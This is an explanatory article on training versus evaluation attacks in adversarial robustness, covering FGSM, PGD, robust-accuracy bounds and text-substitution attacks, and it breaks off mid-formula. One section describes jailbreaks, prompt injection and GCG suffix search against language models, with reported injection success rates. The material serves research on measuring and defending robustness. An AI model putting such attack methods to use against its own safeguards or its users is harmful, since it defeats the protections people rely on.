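# Training Attacks and Evaluation Attacks in Adversarial Robustness

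## Threat models, attacks and adversarial training

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Research on the subject grew quickly in the early 2010s, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to see could make a neural network mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly. An input altered in this way is an *adversarial example*, and a procedure for finding one is an *attack*.

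In *adversarial training*, researchers alter the training inputs with a *training attack* and teach the model to answer correctly anyway. After training, they use an *evaluation attack* to measure how often the model still fails. The same algorithm can serve as both, but an attack that works well for training may be a poor test of the model.

### What the attacker may do

No model resists every possible interference, so a robustness claim needs a *threat model*, a statement of the attacker the claim covers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The US standards institute NIST uses much the same headings in its taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which the OECD summarises.

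An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. For example, a malware author wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless. The attacker's knowledge ranges from *white-box* access, where they have the model's parameters and know how its defence works, to *black-box* access, where they can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Researchers mostly test defences in the white-box setting, following the old security principle that a system should stay safe even when its design is public.

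Capabilities fix the *perturbation set*: all the altered versions of an input that the threat model allows. The standard one for images is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε = 8/255. A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to the range from 0 to 1. For an image $x$ with $d$ such values, the set is

$$\{x' \in [0,1]^d : |x'_i - x_i| \le 8/255 \text{ for every } i\}.$$

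The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change in any single value, so the attacker may change every value in the image, but none by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. An image in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Each value has up to 17 permitted levels, so the ball around one photograph can contain up to 17^3072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits.

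Without constraints, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and a classifier that answered "dog" would be right. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, say that constraints serve two purposes. They reflect what real attackers can get away with, and they make measurement meaningful, since an unconstrained attacker can usually bypass any defence. The ℓ∞ ball serves the second purpose much better than the first. Carlini and colleagues concede that it matches real threats poorly, but defend it because a model that fails within such a small set will almost certainly fail against less constrained attackers too. Other domains need different constraints. For example, an attacker may change a malicious program a great deal, as long as it still does its damage.

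Given a perturbation set, *robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack. *True* robust accuracy is the share on which no allowed attack succeeds. It is much harder to measure because finding the worst allowed input exactly is NP-hard in most practical cases, as Schwinn and colleagues note, so no known method does it efficiently for networks of useful size. Work on language models more often reports the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempted targets on which the attack succeeds.

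### Training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

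Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of labelled data and $S$ is the set of allowed changes δ. The inner maximisation is an attack, which holds the model fixed and finds the allowed change that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the parameters to reduce this worst-case loss. In practice the two alternate. The program takes a small batch of inputs, attacks the current model on each, computes the loss on the altered inputs, and updates the parameters to reduce it. The next batch needs fresh attacks because the update has changed the model.

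If the formula's inner maximum is small enough for an input, no allowed change to that input can fool the model, whatever method the attacker uses to search for one. This guarantee holds only for the true maximum, and a neural network's loss has many separate peaks inside the ball. A real attack finds one of these peaks and returns a loss that may be below the highest.

### FGSM and PGD

The usual attacks on images use gradients to increase the loss. A *forward pass* runs an input through the network to get its output and loss. A *backward pass* works back through the layers to compute how the loss would respond to small changes in the parameters or the input. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the parameters, while an attack uses those with respect to the input.

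Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest such attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

FGSM treats the loss as linear near $x$, so that a change δ raises it by the sum of δᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient with respect to the i-th colour value. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the sum is largest when every value moves by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. The attack needs one forward and one backward pass. It does so much damage because images have so many values. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and average weight size $m$, the changes add up to a shift of ε*mn* in the output, which grows with $n$ even though each change stays the same size. FGSM finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, which is a linear classifier. A deep network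 is only roughly linear near any given image, and the approximation gets worse as ε grows.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops the assumption that one straight line will do. It takes many small steps and measures the gradient afresh at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, the return to the perturbation set. Step by step, the attack runs as follows.

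1. Pick a random starting point inside the ball around $x$.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient at the current point.
3. Move every colour value by the step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Pull back any value that now lies more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for the chosen number of steps.

An evaluator may also restart the attack from several random points and count the model as failing on an image if any run succeeds. For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2 levels each inside a ball of radius 8 levels. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) tested their models in *Fast is better than free* with 50 steps and 10 restarts, abbreviated PGD-50-10. This takes up to 500 forward and 500 backward passes per test image.

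Those passes account for most of the computation in adversarial training. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary parameter update, so training with K steps takes roughly K + 1 times as much as normal training, according to Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. They report training times of 5,418 minutes for a CIFAR-10 network trained with 7-step PGD and 780 minutes for the same kind of network trained normally. FGSM training takes about twice as much computation as normal training, which explains why people have kept trying to make it work.

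### Attacks on language models

A large language model (LLM) reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets around this training, for example to obtain bomb-making instructions that the model would otherwise withhold. A *prompt injection* is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions against the wishes of the people it serves. Cisco distinguishes direct injections, which the attacker types in, from indirect ones, which reach the model through a third party, for example in a web page or e-mail that the model reads on a user's behalf. In that case, the user is the victim.

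Attackers can also retry, so ASR should be reported with the number of attempts allowed. ASR@k is the success rate with k tries per target. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a prompt injection succeeded on the first attempt 17.8% of the time and within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. In a constrained coding environment, it never succeeded in 200 attempts.

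The min-max scheme carries over to LLMs with a change of target. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) describes an inner attack that searches for the perturbation that makes a specified harmful reply most likely. The outer step then trains the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. A common perturbation set is all suffixes of a fixed length that an attacker could append to the prompt.

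Searching that set is slow because tokens can't be changed in small steps. The set is large, with about 10^90 candidates for a 20-token suffix and a 32,000-token vocabulary, and it grows exponentially with suffix length, but the ball around a CIFAR-10 photograph contains vastly more. The gradient shows whether to make a pixel slightly brighter or darker, whereas there is usually no token halfway between two others. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used suffix attack, therefore uses the gradient from one backward pass to pick out promising token swaps, tests hundreds of them with a forward pass each, and keeps the best.

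R2D2, an adversarial training method that Mantas Mazeika and colleagues built on GCG, uses 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for each altered prompt, according to Xhonneux and colleagues. Their own method alters embeddings instead of tokens. An *embedding* is the list of numbers into which a language model first converts a token, and these numbers can change by small amounts, as pixels can. Ten gradient steps on the embeddings take 10 forward and 10 backward passes.

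| Attack | Forward passes per altered input | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 7 |
| PGD-50-10 | 500 | 500 |
| GCG, as R2D2 uses it in training | 2,565 | 5 |
| Embedding attack, 10 steps | 10 | 10 |

On one graphics processor, a single training update took 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with the embedding attack. The R2D2 batches held four times as many prompts, so R2D2 took about 120 times as long per prompt. The gap also depends on the model. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared R2D2 with training on perturbed hidden states, the numbers that pass between a model's inner layers. R2D2 needed about 22 times as much computation per step for a text classifier built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but less than six times as much for one built on the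 much smaller Pythia-1.4B.

### A learning signal and a piece of evidence

In training, an attack supplies examples for the model to learn from. The attack is adequate if the resulting model is robust, since nobody has to draw a conclusion from any individual example. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier using an attack that took a single gradient step per image from a random starting point, and the classifier kept 46% robust accuracy under PGD-50-10 at ε = 8/255. With a larger training step, robust accuracy was zero, a collapse they named catastrophic overfitting.

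Evaluation attacks are used to judge how a model will handle inputs that nobody has tried yet, so a weak attack can make the model look safer than it is. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples of handwritten digits, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Because they used FGSM for both training and testing, the result shows resistance to FGSM but not what would happen if an attack took a second gradient step. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, which he has since replaced with the fuller 2019 guidance, points out that FGSM was never meant as a strong test, and that no realistic attacker can run 10 or 100 steps but not 1,000. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ran between 100 and 10,000 steps when they re-tested published defences.

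### Weak attacks and loose attacks

A *weak* attack searches the perturbation set poorly and often misses successful inputs inside it. A *loose* attack applies the set's boundaries incorrectly and may produce inputs outside them. An attack can have either fault without the other.

FGSM at ε = 8/255 is a weak attack, although every image it produces is within the allowed perturbation. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against FGSM but only 45.8% against 20-step PGD in the same ball. For at least a tenth of the test images, therefore, FGSM missed an allowed image that fooled the network. Even 7-step PGD, the kind of attack used to train the network, lowered its accuracy to 50.0%. In larger balls, FGSM can miss far worse failures. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier defence, tested by its developers only with FGSM, that had a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7. On that scale,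 a change of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey, which leaves a classifier no information to use.

Suppose instead that an evaluator runs PGD-50-10 with a radius of 16/255 against a model whose makers claim robustness at 8/255. This attack is loose, because it allows larger changes than the claim covers, but it is not weak. The larger ball contains the smaller one, so a thorough search of it will seldom miss an image that an allowed change could flip, but it will also flip images that no allowed change could. Carlini and colleagues hold that such a result may be worth publishing, since it shows how narrow the claim is, but that it does not break the defence. The same attack restricted to the 8/255 ball is neither loose nor, by the standards of practical attacks, weak, though even 500 gradient steps cannot prove that no adversarial examples remain.

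Embedding attacks are loose in another way when the threat model covers only typed text, because the altered embeddings generally don't correspond to any tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a version with one gradient step instead of ten, which makes the attack weak as well as loose. This version would be nearly worthless for testing what someone could do to the model by typing. Training with it still improved robustness about as much as training with the ten-step version, with a slightly worse trade-off against the model's usefulness.

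## What the success or failure of an attack proves

An attack that stays inside the perturbation set may miss some adversarial examples, but any misclassified input it finds is a real adversarial example. Robust accuracy measured with such an attack is therefore never lower than true robust accuracy, and it may be much higher. This guarantee doesn't hold for attacks that leave the set, and their results are harder to interpret.

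### A bound in one direction

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, set out the argument with two averages. The *adversarial risk* of a model with parameters θ is its average loss on the worst allowed version of each input:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sup_{x'\in N(x)} \ell(m_\theta(x'), y)\Big]$$

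Here $N(x)$ is the perturbation set around the input $x$, $m_\theta(x')$ is the model's output, ℓ is the loss on a single input, and "sup" means the highest value. Since nobody can compute this for a large network, evaluators choose an attack $f$, which turns each input into one altered version, and measure the loss on that version instead:

$$\hat{L}(\theta, f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(m_\theta(f(\theta,x,y)), y)\big]$$

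Let ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then $L$ is the share of inputs with at least one allowed version that fools the model, and $1 - L$ is true robust accuracy. If $f$ never leaves $N(x)$, the version it returns is one of the candidates over which the supremum runs, so the loss there cannot exceed the supremum. This holds for every input and therefore for the average:

$$\hat{L}(\theta, f) \le L(\theta), \qquad 1 - \hat{L}(\theta, f) \ge 1 - L(\theta)$$

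For example, Mądry and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network against FGSM, 7-step PGD and 20-step PGD. Each score is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy for the images tested, but only the lowest, 45.8%, is of much use.

Ordinary test accuracy has no such bias. It varies around the true value, and a larger test set brings it closer. A larger test set also makes $\hat{L}$ more precise, but only a better attack can narrow the gap between $\hat{L}$ and $L$.

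Evaluators can tighten the bound by running several valid attacks and counting an input as broken if any of them breaks it. Averaging the attacks' results loosens it. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) ran 110 attacks within a single ℓ∞ ball against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. One white-box PGD attack left the classifier with 62.3% accuracy. It withstood all 110 attacks on 56.5% of images, but its average accuracy over the 110 was 77.6%, because many of the added attacks were weak.

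### Obscurity

Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the two averages the model's *obscurity* to the attack:

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

A model has high obscurity to an attack if it has many adversarial examples that the attack doesn't find. Obscurity can't be computed exactly either, because it contains $L$. But any stronger valid attack gives a lower bound on $L$, and therefore on the model's obscurity to the weaker attack.

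In 2018 they used this to re-examine five published defences. They first reproduced each defence's result under roughly the attack its developers had used, then tried attacks designed to defeat it. They limited changes to 8 levels on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10 and 2 levels for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy, original kind of attack | Accuracy, stronger attack | Obscurity, at least |
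|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% or less | 65 points |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 47% or less | 0 points |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | 15 points |
| Random padding and resizing | ImageNet | 36% | 1% or less | 35 points |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | 75 points |

The guided denoiser is a network that cleans an image before the classifier sees it. Its developers tested it on adversarial images built against the classifier alone, and the denoiser removed most of their effect. Uesato and colleagues treated the denoiser and classifier as one network, ran PGD on the whole, and reduced the unchanged model's accuracy from 75% to zero.

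PixelDefend also cleans its inputs, by nudging each image towards one that a second model scores as a likely photograph. The cleaning takes many steps, and gradients shrink almost to zero as they pass back through them. The attackers used SPSA, which needs no gradients. It adds a small random change to the current image, subtracts the same change from the original copy, and compares the losses of the two results. By repeating this with many random changes, it estimates which direction raises the loss. SPSA also broke JPEG compression, which has no usable gradient.

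Adversarial training was the exception. The network kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Two very different searches found nearly the same weak points, which is some evidence that few others remained, though Uesato and colleagues call it far from conclusive.

An attack can miss some adversarial examples because of the quantity it maximises. Most attacks on classifiers raise the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks. With ten classes, an attack could lower that probability to 15% and leave about 9% on each of the nine wrong classes. The loss would be high, but the answer would still be correct. Another altered image might leave 45% on the correct class and put 55% on a single wrong one, which gives a lower loss but a wrong answer. Xia and colleagues observed failed attacks of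 the first kind, with the probability spread over many classes. When they added other losses to the cross-entropy attacks, accuracy inside the same ball fell from 61.9% to 56.5%.

### Four possible outcomes

What an attack proves depends on whether it kept to the perturbation set and whether it fooled the model.

| | The attack succeeds | The attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays inside the set** | The model is vulnerable at this input | This search found nothing, though another might |
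| **Goes outside the set** | The model fails under a wider threat model, and the original claim stands | Evidence of robustness, if the search was good and covered the whole perturbation set |

An attack that succeeds within the allowed set of perturbations proves that the model is not robust on that input, whether the attacker found the perturbation by a lucky guess or by 500 gradient steps. With photographs, anyone can check the proof by subtracting one image from the other to confirm that the change is within the set, and comparing the labels.

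When the target is a language model, researchers must also decide whether its reply is harmful, and they usually leave that to another language model, called a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels for 6,642 replies to attacks, all of which a first automatic judge had flagged as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than chance. Such errors favour attacks that make many attempts, since each reply is another chance for a harmless one to be flagged as harmful. Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts per request, fell from the highest success rate in one comparison to the lowest once the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people also found harmful.

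Judge errors can also push the measured rate down. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result when an attack's true success rate is α:

$$\text{expected ASR} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. Suppose an attack breaks each of two models half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. If TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% for the first model, its measured ASR is 46%. If they are 90% and 30% for the second, its measured ASR is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies. A measured ASR is therefore a lower bound on the true rate only if somebody has checked the successes.

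Whether a valid attack fails depends on the strength of its search as well as on the model. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked a retriever, a model that ranks passages by relevance to a query. The attack made small typing errors and word swaps in an irrelevant passage to make it rank first. After adversarial training, a search of 128 steps succeeded on 9.28% of targets. A search of 512 steps that also tried four times as many variants at each step succeeded on 78.01%. Their threat model sets no limit on the number of edits, so both attacks were valid and the lower figure overstated the model's robustness. If the threat model had allowed only 128 edits, part of the longer search would have fallen outside it.

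Chance also affects whether an attack on a language model succeeds, because these models usually pick their words partly at random. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply, a single attempt will almost always fail, but Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that 392 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one. In an experiment, they sent a Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests without any jailbreak, using a setting that makes replies unusually random. Within 50 attempts each, 83% of the requests produced a reply that the judge counted as a success. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so compliance with them proved nothing about safety.

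An attack that succeeds outside the set shows that the model would fail against a less restricted attacker. Xia and colleagues then attacked their classifier with changes limited in total instead of individually (an ℓ1 bound). Such an attack can alter a few colour values drastically, which the ℓ∞ ball forbids. The share of images that withstood every attack fell from 56.5% to 3.5%. Xia and colleagues count this drop as error in the earlier evaluation, arguing that real attackers won't stay within the ball. But the ℓ∞ claim covers only changes within the ball, so the ℓ1 result doesn't disprove it.

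### When a loose attack fails

A loose attack can choose from more altered inputs than the threat model allows. If it fails to fool the model, two conditions must hold before we can conclude that an attacker with fewer options would do no better.

An attack's failure is evidence of robustness to the whole perturbation set only if the space searched contains that set, as a larger ℓ∞ ball contains a smaller one. Many loose attacks on text do not guarantee this. For example, an attack that draws its replacement words from an automatically compiled list may allow words that change the meaning but omit good synonyms. Its failure is no evidence that the model is robust to the omitted synonyms.

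The other condition is a good search. A search can fail in a large space for the same reasons as in a small one, such as gradients that vanish as they pass through a defence. Doubling the radius of a gradient attack that received no useful gradient from PixelDefend would have made its failure little more informative.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts a number on the quality of the search. Let $q_1$ be the probability that an attack succeeds against a vulnerable model and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. When the attack fails, the odds that the model is vulnerable are multiplied by

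$$\frac{1 - q_1}{1 - q_0}$$

Suppose the odds are even before the attack. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, the factor is 1/9, and a failure lowers the probability that the model is vulnerable from 50% to 10%. If both rates are 0.9, the factor is 1 and a failure carries no information, even though the attack succeeds nine times in ten. A loose attack tends to have a high $q_0$ because it can fool models that no allowed change would fool. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.85$, a failure lowers the probability only to 40%. For any fixed $q_0$ below 1, the factor approaches zero as $q_1$ approaches 1. An exhaustive search of a space that contains the perturbation set has $q_1 = 1$, so its failure proves that the model is not vulnerable.

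These rates are Kaur's illustrations. To measure $q_1$, an evaluator needs to try the same attack on a positive control, a model known to be vulnerable. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but hardly ever report how well the attack worked on them. Evaluators can also easily overcount failures. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, the prompts count as one trial because they aren't independent.

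The formula also applies to fixed lists of prompts. In a test of 520 independent prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, a dangerous model that answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully would give no harmful replies 59% of the time. An acceptable model that answers one in 2,000 harmfully would give none 77% of the time. A test with no harmful replies would therefore lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to about 44%.

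### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 inputs, of which 550 have at least one allowed adversarial version. True robust accuracy is therefore 45%, though the evaluator doesn't know this.

A weak but valid attack finds adversarial versions of 300 of the 1,000 inputs, which gives a robust accuracy of 70%. A loose attack fools the model on 700 inputs, which gives 30%. The evaluator then checks those 700 altered inputs against the threat model and finds that only 200 are allowed. The other 500 don't count, so 800 inputs remain unbroken and the loose attack's estimate rises to 80%.

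| What the evaluator counts | Inputs broken | Robust accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All allowed adversarial versions (unknown to the evaluator) | 550 | 45% | none |
| Successes of the weak valid attack | 300 | 70% | 25 points too high |
| All successes of the loose attack | 700 | 30% | 15 points too low |
| Allowed successes of the loose attack | 200 | 80% | 35 points too high |

A loose attack can thus err in either direction. The raw figure of 30% is not a bound, because it mixes real failures with changes the threat model forbids. The checked figure of 80% is a correct upper bound, but less tight than the one from the weak attack. The loose attack stopped at the first altered input that fooled the model. For 500 inputs, that altered version was forbidden, and the attack did not go on to search for an allowed one.

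The evaluator also cannot tell from the counts how many of the 300 inputs on which the loose attack failed are robust. Apart from the 200 valid successes, 350 inputs are vulnerable. If all 350 are among the 500 discarded inputs, then all of the 300 are robust. The totals are equally consistent with all of the 300 being vulnerable and the search having missed every one.

Pooling the valid results from both attacks can lower the estimate of robust accuracy. If the weak attack's 300 successes include all 200 of the loose attack's valid successes, the estimate stays at 70%. If the two groups don't overlap, it falls to 50%, only five points above the true value.

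### Word substitutions that change the meaning

Attacks on text classifiers have shown that a large share of successes can break the threat model's rules. The usual threat model lets an attacker reword a text as long as the meaning stays the same. A program can't test for meaning directly, so it relies on substitutes such as *cosine similarity*, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction and equals 1 when their directions match. The attack accepts any replacement whose similarity to the original exceeds a threshold.

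In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the altered texts that such attacks produce. They studied TextFooler, which ranks the words of a text by their importance to the classifier and replaces them one by one until the label changes. Its target was BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film and business reviews as positive or negative. They also studied GeneticAttack, which keeps a population of altered texts and combines the most successful to make new ones, on an older type of network. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten people rated each of 100 successful examples on whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

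Morris and colleagues proposed an average rating of 4, "agree", as the standard for a valid attack. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. In one case, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier changed its label from positive to negative, as many human readers would have.

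The researchers then built TFAdjusted, which uses TextFooler's search method with stricter rules. They had people rate pairs of words and passages, then set the thresholds where raters agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. The minimum similarity between an original word and its replacement rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Whole passages needed a similarity of at least 0.98, and the grammar checker had to find no new errors. TFAdjusted applies these rules at every step of the search, so it can reject a replacement that breaks them and try another.

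| Dataset | Meaning score, TextFooler | Meaning score, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (single sentences from film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The attack's success rate also fell below 15% on two datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another. On the single sentences, people could tell altered text from original text 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%; guessing would give 50%.

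Other studies of word substitution reached similar conclusions. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people judge individual replacements by four attacks, then estimated how often every replacement in a successful example would be acceptable. For TextFooler, people accepted 24% of replacements seen in context. If acceptability is independent from word to word, an example with two replacements is valid about 6% of the time and one with three about 1%. Based on how many words each attack usually changes, they concluded that 96% to 99% of the successful examples did not preserve the meaning. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that common automatic checks let through many invalid replacements. In a contest on misleading automated fact-checkers, *OpenFact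 at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reported that human graders judged that only 11% of its altered texts kept their meaning.

Morris and colleagues also tested whether the altered texts were useful for training. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from 9,595 training sentences, and TFAdjusted produced 825. They added each collection to a copy of the original data, trained BERT on the result, and attacked the new models with both methods. They averaged the results over five training runs per dataset. Neither collection significantly changed robustness. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences, while TFAdjusted's slightly raised it.

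TextFooler's developers had reported that adversarial training did increase robustness. Morris and colleagues saw large differences between runs that varied only in their random starting point, and suggested that the earlier result may have come from a single lucky run. But their experiment is a limited test of adversarial training, because they generated all the examples once, against the original model. Min-max training generates new examples against the current model for every batch.

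### A robust model or an unsuitable search

TextFooler's fall in success from 85.0% to 13.9% has two possible explanations. Perhaps few reviews have a meaning-preserving version that fools BERT, and TextFooler's high score came mostly from changes that the strict rules forbid. Or such versions may be common, but a search designed for loose rules may be bad at finding them under strict ones. TextFooler tries to replace words in order of importance, using whatever replacements the rules allow. At a threshold of 0.5, each important word usually has plenty of replacements, but at 0.9 it may have none, and the search may need a less obvious combination of changes to less important words.

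Morris and colleagues tested part of this by running GeneticAttack's more thorough search under TFAdjusted's rules. On the single-sentence reviews, success rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%, although the average number of queries to the model rose from 27 to 4,432. The gain would probably have been larger if the order in which TextFooler tries words had been the main obstacle. But both searches replace single words with their neighbours in the same embedding space, so neither can rephrase a sentence. Morris and colleagues leave open how BERT would fare against paraphrases that keep the meaning.

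A further test removed the rules one at a time. Success on IMDB returned to 87.1% without the word-similarity threshold, compared with 45.0% without the passage threshold and 15.0% without the grammar check. The word-similarity threshold therefore reduces success the most, but this fits either explanation, since removing it both allows forbidden replacements and gives the search more options.

The thresholds may be too strict or too lenient. Hauser and colleagues object that they exclude replacements that people accepted at lower similarity scores. An attack that omits these replacements still gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but a looser one. The average rating of 4.06 could also include many individual examples that raters did not accept, so some of TFAdjusted's successes are probably invalid too.

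The results make it hard to defend TextFooler's 85.0% as a measure of BERT's vulnerability to rewording that preserves meaning. They are much weaker evidence that the remaining 86.1% of IMDB reviews are safe from such rewording. Morris and colleagues don't report testing their search on a model known to be vulnerable to it, so we don't know how often the search finds such changes when they exist.

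## Why an approximate attack can be enough for training

Training uses the attack only to choose the input at which to compute a gradient with respect to the parameters. An attack that misses the worst case is still good enough if a step against that gradient lowers the worst-case loss. Even when the attack fails to find an adversarial example, the model still trains on an altered input, and the next pass through the data attacks the same image again.

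### A linear example

Take a classifier with weights w = (3, −1), which answers +1 if 3x₁ − x₂ is positive and −1 otherwise. The input x = (0.3, 0.4) has the label +1 and a score of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. This is its *margin*, the amount by which the score falls on the correct side of zero. An attacker may change each feature by at most ε = 0.1. A change δ shifts the margin by 3δ₁ − δ₂, so the worst choice is δ = (−0.1, 0.1), which takes away 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and leaves 0.1. For any linear classifier and a label $y$ of +1 or −1, the worst-case margin is

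$$y\,w^\top x - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights.

FGSM finds this worst case in one step, so further steps could not increase the loss. The loss rises as the margin falls, so its gradient with respect to x has the signs (−, +). Moving each feature by 0.1 in those directions gives the worst-case perturbation, δ = (−0.1, 0.1).

Suppose a weaker attack changes only the first feature. In an evaluation at ε = 0.15, it would leave a margin of 0.05 and make the input look robust, although the true worst-case margin is −0.1. The same attack works much better for training. The table shows one parameter update at ε = 0.1, with the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−margin)) and a learning rate of 1. Before the update, the worst-case margin is 0.1.

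| Input used for the update | Its margin | Worst-case margin after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.198 |
| First feature changed, (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.208 |
| FGSM, (0.2, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.238 |

Even the unaltered input helps here, because a single update mostly pushes the score in the right direction. The attack's effect builds up over many updates. Each FGSM example shrinks both weights slightly towards zero, which reduces the penalty $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. The one-feature attack shrinks only the first weight, however long training runs. If it skipped a random feature each time instead, it would shrink both, only more slowly. A training attack can therefore work despite mistakes if it doesn't repeat the same one every time. Single-step attacks on deep networks sometimes fail for a related reason.

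### Danskin's theorem

In a deep network, the worst perturbation moves as the parameters change, and it isn't obvious that a trainer can ignore this movement when differentiating the worst-case loss. A theorem that John Danskin proved in the 1960s gives conditions under which this is safe. Write $g(\theta,\delta)$ for the loss $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ on one input and

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in S} g(\theta,\delta)$$

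for its worst case. As Mądry and colleagues state the theorem, it requires that:

- the set S is non-empty and compact, as the ε-ball is;
- g is differentiable in θ for every δ in S;
- the gradient $\nabla_\theta g$ is continuous in θ and δ together.

Then φ has a slope in every direction h, given by

$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta),$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of all perturbations that reach the maximum. If there is only one, δ*, then φ is differentiable at θ and

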